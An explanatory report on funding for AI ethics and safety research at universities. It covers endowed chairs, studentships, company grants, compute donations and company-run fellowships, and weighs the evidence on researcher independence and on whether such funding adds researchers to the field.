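# Funding university posts and studentships in AI ethics and safety: effects on research agendas, independence and the supply of researchers

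## What is being funded, and why pay for students and professors?

AI companies, charitable foundations and governments pay for professorships, doctoral studentships, research grants and computing time at universities so that more people will study the ethics and safety of artificial intelligence. A studentship (Americans call it a fellowship) covers one graduate student's fees and living costs. A donor can endow a chair, or named professorship, for a few million dollars. Supporters think the two fields have too few trained researchers and that universities can supply more. Critics point out that some funders sell the technology under study, and suspect that these funders gain influence over what questions academics ask and what they say in public.

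### AI ethics and AI safety

AI ethics is research on the moral, social and legal effects of AI systems, such as unfair treatment, surveillance and accountability. AI safety is research on preventing AI systems, especially highly capable ones, from causing serious harm through misuse, failure or the pursuit of unintended goals. Both fields include technical work, which builds or tests systems and methods, and non-technical work, which uses philosophy, law, social science or policy analysis.

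One example of technical ethics work is a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. They tested commercial face-analysis systems on photographs of people with different skin tones and found error rates of up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women, against at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, trace the whole field of AI ethics back to empirical studies of this kind. A non-technical example is a 2019 paper in which Andrew Selbst and colleagues argued that computer scientists who build "fair" algorithms fall into recurring traps because they leave out the social setting where people use them.

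Some technical AI safety research looks for ways to supervise AI systems when people cannot check their answers. In "debate", a technique that Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, a second system (often a copy of the first) attacks the first system's answer, the first system defends it, and a human supervisor decides which side won. Researchers then use her verdict to train the system. As Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) explain in *What Is AI Safety?*, the hope is that a person can judge the exchange even when she could not judge the answer alone. Researchers can test this on tasks where the model knows more than the supervisor but less than an expert, and have the expert mark the result. Other safety work is non-technical. For example, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft agreement between states whose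 measures include spending on education and recruitment for AI monitoring and safety research.

Researchers disagree about where AI ethics ends and AI safety begins. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think that any project aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI belongs to AI safety, which would include the face-analysis study. They concede that many people in the field reserve the label for catastrophic risks from future systems. A donor who gives money for "AI safety" therefore funds different research depending on which definition the selection committee uses.

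*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) sorted 3,550 papers and found that ethics papers concentrate on discrimination, above all bias in automated decisions, while safety papers concentrate on badly specified systems and the difficulty of monitoring what a system does. Researchers in both fields worry about opaque models, unreliable benchmarks and weak governance, but they seldom work together on these problems. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) found that 83.1% of collaborations stay inside one field.

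Safety research has recently grown faster than ethics research. Silva and Oduro found that safety made up 0.5% of accepted papers at ten large conferences in 2020 and 6.4% in 2025, by which time it had overtaken ethics. The exact shares deserve some caution because Silva and Oduro are critics of AI safety and used a language model to sort papers by title and abstract. Roytburg and Miller, who started from keywords, counted nearly equal numbers of purely safety and purely ethics papers over 2020–2025 (2,874 and 2,959), which suggests that any lead for safety is recent.

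### Field-building

Field-building is spending meant to enlarge or strengthen a research field rather than to buy one particular result. A studentship is the clearest example. The University of York advertised a doctorate in safe AI with a deadline in January 2026. UKRI, the British government's research funder, covers tuition and a tax-free stipend of £31,000 for students with home fee status. Field-building also happens outside degree courses. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians to enter the field, directs beginners to MATS and SPAR, two programmes that pair newcomers with mentors for a first research project.

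The main steps since the first large grants:

- **2015:** The Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit, awards about $7 million to 37 AI safety projects, mostly from a donation by Elon Musk.
- **2016:** Open Philanthropy, a US grantmaker, gives about $5.6 million to start the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley.
- **2018:** The two main AI ethics conferences, AIES and FAccT, begin.
- **2019:** Facebook promises $7.5 million for an AI ethics institute at the Technical University of Munich.
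- **2022:** The FTX Future Fund starts paying for AI safety work and collapses within the year, along with the cryptocurrency exchange behind it.
- **2023:** The US National Science Foundation (NSF) and Open Philanthropy open a joint grant programme on safe machine learning.
- **2025:** FAR.AI, a safety non-profit, secures over $30 million in commitments, according to its announcement, *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Supporters include Coefficient Giving, the renamed Open Philanthropy.
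- **2026:** *Math for AI safety* lists the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, beside three private grantmakers as sources of money.

### How universities pay for research

Doctoral students in computing rarely pay for their own degrees. According to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Primary source of support for full-time graduate students*, the United States had 20,604 full-time doctoral students in computing in 2024. The university was the main source of funding for 61.2% of them, the federal government for 22.5%, other American payers (a category that mixes companies with foundations) for 4.8%, and foreign payers for 1.3%. The remaining 10.1% mainly paid their own way, compared with 76.8% of master's students in computing.

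So companies were the main payer for at most about 6% of these students. They may support more students indirectly, because a company's donation can pass through a university account before it reaches a student, and a count of main payers might not identify the donor. Still, if company money has a large effect on AI research, it probably isn't by paying for most of the students.

The route by which money reaches a student also varies by discipline. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Research doctorate recipients' primary source of financial support* gives the main source of support for people who finished US doctorates in 2024:

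| Field | Research assistantship or traineeship | Teaching assistantship | Fellowship, scholarship or dissertation grant | Own resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | 57.7% | 15.9% | 14.9% | 7.5% |
| Social sciences | 15.4% | 33.6% | 32.2% | 14.9% |
| Humanities | 2.1% | 39.6% | 36.9% | 18.0% |

In a research assistantship, the professor usually wins a grant for a particular project, the grant pays the student, and the student does the project. If the grant runs out before the student has finished, the professor has to find another one or move the student onto teaching. A computer scientist with four students therefore watches closely who is offering money and for what. A philosopher whose students live on teaching and fellowships has less need to, though the same arrangement may make a single outside fellowship matter more to what a philosophy department can take on.

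The sources of funding change with politics. The NSF is a major source of federal support for university computer science, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)*. Congress had authorised $17.8 billion for the agency for the 2026 fiscal year, but the budget request was for about $3.9 billion (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The request was only a proposal, and a stopgap law kept the NSF at its 2025 level until the end of January 2026. But a professor planning a five-year doctorate has to take the proposal seriously, and money from a company or foundation becomes more attractive when the usual funding looks uncertain.

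Endowing a chair may not add a professor. Under the University of Oregon's *Named and Endowed Faculty Positions*, a gift of $2 million establishes a chair, and the university may give the title to someone already on its staff. That person then receives a $15,000 stipend and $25,000 of research money a year, and can spend the research money on graduate assistants. Anything the endowment earns beyond these fixed payments can relieve the dean's budget, unless the gift agreement rules that out. At the 4.5% annual payout rate given in the University of Minnesota's *Establishing a CSE Chair or Professorship*, $2 million would yield $90,000 a year, roughly double the $40,000 in fixed payments at Oregon. A donor who wants an additional professor of AI ethics, rather than a new title for an existing one, has to negotiate for that and pay a good deal more.

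Chairs need not be permanent either. The University of Minnesota's *University Endowed Chairs* policy allows a ten-year chair, for which the donor pays a tenth of the full endowment each year. The university will eventually have to ask for more money to keep such a chair, whereas the donor of a permanent endowment has already handed over the capital.

Grants and donations are either gifts, which carry no agreed deliverable, or sponsored research, which runs under a contract that sets the work and the rights to it. According to Harvard's *Policy on Distinguishing Gifts vs Sponsored Awards*, a sponsor agrees a specific research plan and budget, must approve changes of key staff, receives progress reports, and can end the agreement or demand repayment if the university does not fulfil it. A donor may get a general report and can very rarely recover the money. UIDP's *Contract Accord 11*, a set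 of guidelines for dealings between universities and companies, adds that a company making a gift gets no preview of papers and no intellectual property. Columbia University forbids donors to direct appointments or research, or to steer research towards a particular result or point of view.

On paper, a gift leaves the professor freer than a contract does. It also leaves the professor less secure, because a contract commits the sponsor for a fixed period and a gift commits the donor to nothing further. A company that dislikes a paper cannot take back money it has already given, but it can decline to give more without explaining why. Harvard counts money as a gift only if it does not serve the funder's primary business purpose, a test that is hard to apply when a company that sells AI pays for research on making AI safe.

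### The argument for field-building

The case for spending on students and professors rests on five premises, which supporters do not always state separately.

1. The field lacks trained people. *Building the field of AI safety* backs this up by observing that the AI industry is growing even faster than the safety field, in both money and staff. That comparison shows a widening gap. It does not quite show a shortage, which would appear as vacancies that employers cannot fill or projects that nobody has time to do. The question that tests this premise is whether studentships and chairs add researchers, and where those researchers go.

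2. Universities train these people. For anyone who needs a doctorate this is close to true by definition. It is less clear for engineers, who can learn on the job or through a mentoring programme. The same question tests it, since the useful comparison is between a doctorate and the shorter routes.

3. Money is what limits training. If the real bottleneck is supervisors, or willing applicants, a new studentship may only change who pays for a student who would have enrolled anyway. What matters is the counterfactual effect: the difference between what happened with the funding and what would have happened without it. Whether studentships add researchers is again the direct test. What AI companies have paid for, and on what terms, matters here as well, because some researchers may be short of computing time or access to models and have no trouble finding a stipend.

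4. The people trained will work on the problem. Many have a strong reason to do something else. Among people who finished US computing doctorates in 2024 with a job lined up, the median expected salary was $180,000 in industry and $70,000 in a postdoctoral post. Some company jobs are safety jobs, of course, so leaving the university does not mean leaving the problem. Where graduates go is one test. Another is whether company money has shaped the questions that the two fields ask, since a person can stay in the field and still work on a narrow part of it. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) raises this worry about existing safety fellowships: they train junior researchers effectively but reproduce the field's preference for technical methods over research with human participants.

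5. University work adds something that company work does not. Without this premise a donor might as well pay a company to hire more safety staff. The addition could be research with no commercial use, or findings that a company would rather not publish. Two later questions test it: how the work of researchers with company ties differs from that of others, and whether a funded academic can criticise the company that pays. *Studying People to Study AI* proposes that non-profits stand between companies and researchers to shield research from commercial influence, a proposal that makes sense only if direct company funding puts this advantage at risk.

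The argument relies on all five premises, but it would not always fail if one of them were false. If supervisors are the bottleneck, money for chairs could still help where money for studentships would not. If short mentoring programmes train engineers as well as doctorates do, the money should go to those programmes instead. But the premise about what universities add is essential, because it is the reason to spend the money at a university rather than elsewhere.

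Another objection comes from AI ethics. Roytburg and Miller describe a "distraction argument", on which attention to extreme future risks draws talent and funding away from harms that people already suffer. On that view, funding a safety studentship can take a student away from AI ethics. The strength of the objection depends on whether new money brings new people into research or mostly moves existing researchers around, which is the question raised by the third premise.

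### Three senses of independence

A researcher's independence is the freedom to choose the question, to publish the answer and to criticise the funder. These freedoms often go together, so it is easy to check for one and assume the others.

A professor of computer science might receive an unrestricted gift from a company that makes chatbots and use it to pay two doctoral students. Nobody at the company reads her drafts, and she publishes whatever she finds. She would like to study whether the company's chatbot harms teenagers, but she hopes for a second gift, so she studies something else. No rule limits her choice of question, but her need for the next gift keeps her away from the subject where her freedom to publish would matter most.

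The reverse is also possible. A colleague signs a sponsored contract that lets the same company set his research question but protects his right to publish. At weekends he writes newspaper columns criticising the company. He has given up the choice of question but kept the other two freedoms, to publish and to criticise his funder.

University rules deal with some of this. Oregon says that donors cannot direct research agendas. It also expects the holder of an endowed chair to keep in regular touch with the donor, with one or two requests a year for news of activities and accomplishments. This is ordinary courtesy towards someone who has given $2 million, and is not evidence that anyone at Oregon has censored themselves. But a ban on directing research cannot stop a professor from avoiding a subject unprompted, and neither her contract nor her list of publications would show a study she decided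 not to start. Detecting that kind of influence would require comparing what funded and unfunded researchers choose to work on, and then working out whether the money changed their choices or went to people who had already made them.

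## What have AI companies paid for in universities, and on what terms?

Much of AI companies' funding for universities supports AI research in general, and only part of it goes to ethics or safety. The terms depend heavily on the kind of funding. A company that endows a chair has almost no decisions to make after it has paid, whereas a company that runs its own fellowship can choose the researcher, suggest the subject and supply the mentor.

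### Chairs and postdoctoral posts

Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, has established chairs in machine learning at the universities of Alberta, Cambridge and Oxford and at University College London (UCL), according to its *Making AI more accessible for the next generation*. Machine learning is the branch of AI in which systems learn from data, so these are general AI posts rather than posts in ethics or safety, though the title doesn't stop a holder from working on either. For example, Neil Lawrence, who holds the Cambridge chair, published *The Atomic Human* in 2024, a book about how people differ from machines and how AI affects society.

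The most important choice a company makes when it endows a chair is the field. Under rules like Oregon's and Columbia's, the university and the professor make the later decisions, and a company that has already paid for a permanent endowment has little leverage over them. But the field stays fixed when the professor retires. A university with a chair in machine learning will look for another machine learning professor, even if by then it would rather hire a lawyer who studies automated decisions.

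Google DeepMind also funds postdoctoral fellowships, and states that it does not direct the research and that fellows may pursue any direction they wish. Applicants need a doctorate in machine learning, computer science, statistics or another relevant scientific field, so a philosopher with a thesis on algorithmic fairness would probably not qualify. The entry rules therefore favour people whose training inclines them towards technical topics.

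Some money for AI ethics posts comes from individuals rather than companies. Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, gave Bowdoin College in Maine $50 million for research and teaching on AI ethics. USC's *Who's Shaping Tomorrow's AI Ethics?* (2025) cites the gift as an example of corporate funding, but Hastings gave his own money. The distinction is less clear in his case because he joined the board of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, two months after Bowdoin announced the gift.

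### Studentships

Google DeepMind has paid for master's scholarships since 2017. The scheme has reached 26 universities in 13 countries, according to the Martingale Foundation's *Martingale Postgraduate Foundation Partners with Google DeepMind to Fund Scholarships*.

The University of Edinburgh's *DeepMind Scholarships* gives the terms of one award for 2024–25. The award covered £17,100 in fees, £17,668 for living costs, £2,200 for travel to academic events and £1,700 for equipment, a total of £38,668. The scholar had to take Edinburgh's master's degree in AI and meet a mentor from DeepMind, but had no other obligations to the company. The award was for UK residents who could not otherwise afford to take up their place and who were women, Black or from another ethnic minority. Edinburgh's School of Informatics made the final choice and kept admission decisions separate from scholarship decisions.

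These terms give DeepMind almost no say over what a scholar studies or writes. DeepMind gives up less control this way than it would with a doctorate, because a one-year master's includes little research to steer. Its money widens access to AI degrees, and the mentoring introduces students to the company early. A scholar could write her dissertation on fairness or safety, but the terms don't favour either subject, so any increase in the supply of ethics and safety researchers is incidental.

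Google DeepMind has since begun funding students through other organisations. The Martingale Foundation, a British charity that supports postgraduates from poorer backgrounds, now runs the UK awards, and the Institute of International Education administers awards for scholars selected by universities elsewhere. The company also pays for other general AI schemes: a master's programme in AI for science at the African Institute for Mathematical Sciences, which aims to support 160 African students by July 2027, and summer research placements that 11 British universities ran for undergraduates in 2026.

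Mace AI's fellowship at the University of Virginia is much smaller and much more closely related to safety. Mace AI is a security company that attacks its clients' AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence, such as running code or handling accounts) to find weaknesses before criminals do. In October 2026 it announced that it would pay for one doctoral student in the Aikyam Lab, whose head, Chirag Agarwal, studies how to explain AI systems' decisions and how far people can trust them. The UVA School of Data Science's *As AI Agents Advance, New Fellowship Backs UVA Safety Research* (2026) calls the money a gift. The funding covers the 2026–27 academic year and can be renewed.

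A year of funding is awkward for an American doctorate in computing, which usually takes about five years. Mace AI will have to decide whether to renew at about the time the student has her first results. If the company declines, Agarwal will have to replace the money, so he has good reason to want it to be pleased with the first year.

Mace AI also has a business interest in the lab's work, which includes methods for evaluating AI agents, the service the company sells. Its funding would be at least questionable as a gift under Harvard's business-purpose test. Mace AI (2026) says it pays a university instead of keeping the work in-house so that researchers outside the company can inspect and verify the methods. Greg Frank, its chief scientist, would also like someone to work out how to measure harm that several agents cause together when no single one looks dangerous. That is a good research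 question, and a company that tests agents would profit from the answer. Mace AI may be motivated by both public benefit and profit. The public benefit depends on whether the student publishes the methods in full, including any that show a weakness in Mace AI's own tests.

### Research grants

Companies have tried several ways of giving research grants.

DeepMind made unusually explicit promises about grants for ethics research. When it set up its Ethics & Society unit in October 2017, it promised to make its outside research grants unrestricted, never to try to influence the results of studies it commissioned, and to disclose its funding whenever it published jointly with outside researchers. These promises protect a study's findings more than the choice of question, because whoever commissions a study has usually decided its subject.

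In 2019 Amazon and the US National Science Foundation (NSF) each committed up to $10 million over three years to a joint programme on fairness in AI. Academics applied to the NSF, whose reviewers judged the proposals. Amazon took no part in selecting the winners, so it could not use the programme to reward friendly professors or pass over hostile ones. But it had helped choose the subject. Fairness covers questions like Buolamwini and Gebru's, about unequal error rates in face analysis. A proposal to study whether the police should use face recognition at all would have fitted the subject less well, and in 2019 Amazon was selling face recognition to the police. Companies can also leave the choice of projects to others by paying into a fund that someone else manages, such as the AI Safety Fund or the Alignment Project.

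In December 2023, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, opened a $10 million grant competition for research on "superalignment", OpenAI's term for keeping human control over AI systems far more capable than people. University laboratories, non-profits and individual researchers could apply for between $100,000 and $2 million. Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, half as a stipend and half for computing and other research costs.

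The sums were generous and, unlike the DeepMind scholarships, entirely for safety. But OpenAI dissolved its superalignment team in May 2024, five months after announcing the money. A student who had won a fellowship that spring could still use it. However, she had begun to specialise in a subject whose main advocates were leaving the company, and the team most likely to argue for a second round of funding no longer existed. Students depend on the company's priorities throughout their training, but those priorities can change within a few months, and no term in a grant agreement protects students against that.

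The value of a grant can also be hard to interpret. USC reports that Microsoft contributed over $500,000 in "resources" to the Michigan Institute for Data Science for research on responsible AI. That might pay for a doctoral student and a postdoctoral researcher for several years if it were all cash, but for fewer people or none if much of it were software or computing time.

### Facebook's institute in Munich

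In January 2019 Facebook promised an initial $7.5 million over five years to fund an independent Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) (Quiñonero Candela, 2019, *Facebook and the Technical University of Munich Announce New Independent TUM Institute*). TUM described the money as a gift that would speed up its existing plan to bring ethics and the social sciences into engineering.

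Facebook gave the institute $1.5 million a year, a large sum relative to the existing centre for technology and society where TUM housed it. The centre had 58 research staff and four professorships, according to the science ministry's answer in the Bayerischer Landtag's *Anfragen zum Plenum zur Plenarsitzung am 23. Januar 2019* (2019), a record of questions in the Bavarian parliament. If the institute spent the money only on salaries, it might employ fifteen junior researchers at German pay levels, increasing the centre's research staff by about a quarter.

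Christoph Lütge, the business ethics professor who became the institute's director, described the terms in Times Higher Education's *Facebook funded AI ethics institute faces independence questions*. He had a written assurance that the institute could spend the money on any research it liked, and said he would not have accepted the money otherwise. No Facebook employee would sit on the advisory board. Facebook would share tools and expertise to help researchers focus on problems that arise at scale, and the researchers would share their opinions with Facebook and others.

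Lütge also argued that the institute would feel little pressure to please Facebook because it would spend the money on doctoral and postdoctoral researchers with temporary contracts. This is partly right, because a university that creates permanent professorships with company money has to find the salaries elsewhere if the company stops paying, while a temporary contract ends. But the people on those contracts may feel the pressure instead. A postdoctoral researcher whose job ends in the fifth year has more reason to hope for a second grant than a tenured professor does, and Facebook had left open the possibility of one by calling the grant "initial". Lütge's search for other backers would probably do more for the institute's independence than temporary contracts, since it would give the institute other sources of money.

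Few people outside the university could check the contract. In July 2019 Verena Osgyan, a Green member of the Bavarian parliament, asked the state government what it contained. The science ministry replied that any influence by Facebook was ruled out, but admitted that it did not have the contract (Bayerischer Landtag, *Anfragen zum Plenum zur Plenarsitzung am 16./17./18. Juli 2019*, 2019). The ministry was relying on TUM's statement that Facebook had set no conditions, and on the university's own codes of conduct for fundraising and research.

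Christian Kreiss, a professor at Aalen University of Applied Sciences and a critic of the arrangement, later wrote in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* that TUM needed Facebook's prior written approval to appoint a different director. This gave Facebook a veto over who could replace the man who decided which studies to run, though no power over any particular study. Under Harvard's criteria such a right belongs to sponsored research, so an American university might have hesitated to call the money a gift.

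The veto matters more because the institute's tasks included drafting AI ethics guidelines for society, industry and legislators. Facebook was therefore paying for advice to the people who might regulate it. The written freedom to choose topics was still valuable, and Lütge could have used it to study Facebook. But the public assurances about the gift covered what the institute could research, not what would happen if TUM wanted a director whom Facebook disliked.

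### Computing time and access to models

In October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia pledged British researchers computing time worth $50 million a year for five years, according to CNA's *Nvidia pledges $250 million to UK AI safety research*. This is by far the largest company commitment to ethics or safety discussed here, worth more than thirty times as much per year as Facebook's gift to Munich.

Nvidia reserves the computing time for research on the safety and security of AI agents. Most of it is for the wider British field. A smaller part supports Imperial College London and two laboratories: the British Open-Ended Learning and Discovery Lab (BOLD), led by Oxford, and the Science of Fundamental AI Research Lab (SOFAIR), led by UCL. Researchers will get access through Nvidia's British cloud partners.

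Donating computing time limits which research can benefit, even before anybody allocates it. It helps a group that wants to run thousands of tests on an agent, but not a lawyer who wants to know who is liable when the agent causes harm. It also cannot pay stipends, so it is useful only to universities that have found researchers and the money for their salaries elsewhere. In cash, $50 million would cover nearly a thousand master's scholarships at Edinburgh's 2024–25 rate. The donation may also cost Nvidia less than $50 million a year to provide, because the price of computing time includes profit as well as the cost of chips and electricity.

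Someone will also have to decide what counts as safety. Neither BOLD, which works on AI systems that learn and adapt alongside people, nor SOFAIR, which works on new open-source designs for AI, is purely a safety laboratory. Research that makes an agent more dependable also makes it easier to sell, and agents run on the kind of chips Nvidia makes. The computing time would go to people looking for ways agents fail if "agentic safety" is read strictly, but it could go to ordinary product research if the term is read loosely. Carrillo (2026), in *NVIDIA donates $250 million to AI safety research in UK*, found that Imperial had given no details of which projects or departments would benefit. Her article appeared only eight days after the pledge, so Imperial may simply not have chosen them yet.

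AI developers can also give researchers access to their models. Anthropic, for example, has a programme that gives safety researchers free credits for its API, which lets other people's software send requests to its models. These credits cost a developer little, and for some research no other funder could supply a substitute, because a researcher studying how a particular company's model behaves has to use that model. If the company later withdraws her credits, she may be able to pay for access, but if it retires the model, nobody outside the company can repeat her experiment.

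### Fellowships that the company hosts

AI companies also run fellowships without going through universities. Anthropic started one in late 2024. In April 2026, OpenAI announced its Safety Fellowship, a pilot for outside researchers to run from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027 (OpenAI, 2026).

OpenAI selects the fellows and gives each a monthly stipend, computing support and a mentor from its staff. Fellows can work remotely or from a shared office in Berkeley. Applicants did not need particular qualifications, and the company invited social scientists as well as computer scientists. Its priority areas include ethics, safety evaluation, oversight of AI agents and severe misuse. Each fellow should produce a substantial piece of work, such as a paper, benchmark or dataset, by the end of the fellowship.

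OpenAI's fellowship covers a broad list of subjects, but it lasts under five months, which suits some of them better than others. A programmer can build a benchmark and test several models on it in that time. A sociologist who wants to interview content moderators would spend much of it gaining their trust and getting ethical approval, though she might manage a pilot study.

OpenAI describes its fellows' research as independent, but it will give them API credits rather than access to its internal systems. A fellow who suspects that a problem arises during training can therefore examine only the released model. OpenAI also selects the fellows and mentors them throughout the fellowship. University rules on gifts and contracts give researchers some protection from their funders, but a fellow has this protection only if she also belongs to a university and its rules cover the work.

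According to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026), OpenAI announced the fellowship hours after *The New Yorker* reported that the company had dissolved both its superalignment team and another team that worked on readiness for highly capable AI. The report may have affected the day of the announcement, but it can hardly have caused the fellowship, since a programme with mentors, an office and a timetable takes more than a few hours to organise. More importantly, members of an internal safety team can usually see unreleased models and object before a release, while visiting fellows can do neither. If a company replaced its internal team with fellows, the number of people working on safety might stay the same, but they would have much less access.

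### Which terms the company controls

The table sets out the terms case by case. For chairs it gives the usual university rules, since those apply whoever the donor is.

| Funding | Who picks the person | Who picks the topic | Who may publish | How long it lasts | How the company can end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endowed chair | University | Donor names the field; professor chooses within it | Professor | Permanently, or for a fixed term such as ten years | Cannot recover a permanent endowment; can decline to extend a fixed term |
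| DeepMind master's scholarship at Edinburgh | University, within set eligibility rules | Student, within an AI degree | Student; no duties beyond study and mentoring | One year | Can stop funding new scholars |
| Mace AI doctoral fellowship at Virginia | Not announced; the student belongs to an existing lab | Broad area named in the gift | Student and lab, under ordinary gift rules | One year, renewable | Can decline to renew |
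| Amazon and NSF grants | NSF | Funders set the theme; academics propose projects | Academics | Three-year programme | Can leave the programme; has no say over which projects win |
| Facebook's institute at Munich | University, but a new director needed Facebook's approval | Institute | Institute | Five years | Can decline to give a second grant |
| Nvidia computing time | Some recipients named in the pledge | Must concern the safety or security of agents | Researchers, if universities treat it as a gift | Five years | Can decline to extend it |
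| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | OpenAI | Fellow, with OpenAI's priorities and mentor | Fellow is expected to produce a paper or similar output | Under five months | Ends by itself; OpenAI decides whether to run another |

Companies rarely seem to claim a right to stop publication. They have more influence over which subjects get funded and whether the funding continues. A university that checks only for censorship clauses would approve nearly every arrangement in the table, including the one that gave Facebook a veto over the next director.

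Facebook promised the Munich institute complete freedom of topic but had a say in who ran it. Amazon had no say in who won funding from its programme, though it helped to choose the topic, fairness. Amazon's arrangement looks safer for a researcher who wants to criticise the company, provided that her criticism concerns fairness, because in Munich she would have needed the agreement of a director whom Facebook had a say in choosing.

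### The sums compared with company research budgets

These gifts are a small fraction of what the companies spend on their own research. Facebook reported research and development costs of $13.6 billion in its 2019 annual report, so the Munich institute received about $1 for every $9,000 the company spent on its own research. Nvidia spent $12.9 billion on research and development in the financial year that ended in January 2025. Its British pledge is worth about $1 a year for every $260 of that spending, or less if its research budget has grown since.

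The ratios do not measure how much a company cares about ethics or safety, because research and development budgets at these companies also cover headsets, chip design and much else, and some of the money pays for safety staff. Comparing the gifts with each company's spending on its own ethics and safety research would be better, but companies seldom publish that figure.

The ratios show how much more a grant's renewal matters to the recipient than to the company. Facebook could have cancelled the Munich money without any visible effect on its accounts. If it had done so before the institute found other backers, most of the institute's junior researchers would have lost their jobs.

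## Do studentships and chairs add researchers, and where do they go?

Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute have both funded doctorates in AI safety. Their schemes provide good evidence of what a safety studentship costs, but much weaker evidence of whether it adds a researcher to the field.

### Two doctoral schemes

According to Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2022), it gave eleven doctoral students in machine learning about $1.84 million over five years. It had supported eight students in 2019, ten in 2020 and four in 2021, and the average over the four years was about $226,000 a student. Open Philanthropy looked for academic excellence and an interest in making the long-term impact of AI central to the student's research. It then let fellows decide which questions mattered most, which is unusual freedom for computing students.

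The Future of Life Institute's Vitalik Buterin fellowship pays five years of fees, $10,000 for research expenses and, at universities in the United States, Britain and Canada, a stipend of $40,000 a year. The institute's *Technical PhD Fellowships* lists fifteen fellows, eight from 2022 and seven from the next three years. The two schemes' 2022 fellows add up to nineteen, but the funders split the cost of five students, so together they supported fourteen new people that year.

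The Institute now requires its fellows to make a pledge about working for companies that are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work at least as well as people) and are not pushing for strong, binding regulation. Fellows who take a job at such a company within two years of finishing must donate half of their gross pay, including stock options, to a charity agreed with the Institute. The Institute names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, and applies the pledge even to jobs on their safety teams.

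The pledge makes a company job less lucrative, but half the median company salary for new American computing PhDs is still more than the median postdoctoral salary. The leading AI companies can also pay far more than the median. The pledge may sway people who are undecided, but probably not those who want to study unreleased models that no university can give them access to.

The Future of Life Institute will not take applications in autumn 2026 for this scheme, for its doctoral fellowships in US–China AI governance or for its technical postdoctoral fellowships. The Institute's *Fellowships* says it is pausing to reflect on the programme and reassess its direction, and gives no date for a decision. The pause could reflect disappointing results, a change of strategy or something else.

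The Institute says that its fellows have advanced critical research and joined leading institutions. It lists papers by some of them but doesn't report how many finished their doctorates, stayed in the field or joined companies. Individual careers are easier to trace. Zhijing Jin, whom both the Institute and Open Philanthropy supported, is now an assistant professor at the University of Toronto. Adam Gleave, another member of Open Philanthropy's 2022 class, co-founded the safety non-profit FAR.AI.

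These are impressive careers, but it is hard to know how much the fellowships contributed to them. When Open Philanthropy announced his award, Gleave was in the fifth year of his doctorate at Berkeley and already working on how to check the goals that AI systems learn.

### Short training programmes

MATS, whose mentoring programme lasts about three months, has published more about what its alumni do. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) reports a survey of people from the first four programmes. Of those who replied, 78% were working on AI alignment or control, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend or limiting the damage if they don't.

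Only 72 people replied, or 46% of the alumni. If all the nonrespondents had left the field, the share still in it would be about 36%. If they had all stayed, it would be about 90%. The true share is probably between 36% and the 78% found among respondents, since people who have left a field have less reason to answer questions about it. MATS's 2025 alumni survey may be biased in the same way, since an analysis of it found that respondents were disproportionately engaged and successful.

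MATS also followed up participants in the extension of its spring 2024 programme. Within five months, 61% were working full-time on AI safety and another 22% were doing some related work. This group had an advantage, because MATS had seen their work before extending their funding.

Averages may miss the most important effects of such programmes. One respondent to the earlier MATS survey wrote that Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, "would counterfactually not exist without MATS". If that is right, one participant may have created more jobs in AI safety than most of a cohort filled. But this is a founder's opinion of their own history, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the programme.

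Comparing MATS's 78% with a doctoral completion rate would be unfair, because a three-month programme can select people who already know how to program or do research, often because a university taught them. A donor needs to know what each kind of scheme adds to a person's earlier training, and neither kind has published a good answer.

### How many people work on AI safety?

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that about 600 full-time-equivalent staff work on technical AI safety and 500 on non-technical AI safety. The analyst listed 70 technical and 49 non-technical organisations, then made a self-described intuitive guess at the size of each from staff pages, LinkedIn and published work. The total of 1,100 is up from the 400 the same analyst estimates for 2022, but part of the increase comes from adding organisations that the first list had missed.

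One reader noticed that an organisation appeared twice, which would make the count too high. Another pointed out that the new version had raised the totals for past years, and suggested that the current count might therefore be 50–100% too low. That would put the technical field at 900 to 1,200 people.

A list of organisations will also tend to miss a professor in an ordinary computer science department who has two students working on safety. The count is therefore least reliable for the people studentships and chairs support. The count also excludes AI ethics.

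The fourteen students of 2022 were equal to about 5% of the analyst's estimate of the technical field at the time. Most students who started a doctorate that year would not have finished by 2025, yet the field grew by roughly a fifth each year, so most of its growth must have come by other routes, such as company hiring and people changing subject in mid-career. But a scheme with a hundred places would be large for such a small field.

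### What would have happened anyway

American computing students with strong records usually get funding for their doctorates. If a foundation offers a fellowship to a student whom Berkeley would have funded, Berkeley can spend the money it saves on another student. If it does, the foundation has added a computer scientist, who may work on something unrelated to safety.

The fellowship might still change what its holder studies. With her own funding, she can propose a safety project for which her professor has no grant. The field then gains a researcher even though the university has the same number of students. She still needs a supervisor who is interested in the project, because it is hard to spend five years on work that her professor considers a distraction.

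How students are selected makes it harder to judge whether funding adds researchers. A committee that picks brilliant students who already care about AI safety will get excellent results, but many of those students would have succeeded in the field without help. If it picks people who have never thought about safety, fewer will stay, but those who do are more likely to be there because of the funding. The Future of Life Institute tries to deal with this by funding people who have already started a doctorate only if they would not otherwise have funding for existential safety research. It has no such test for people applying to start one, and applicants who do face the test have an obvious reason to say they have no other funding.

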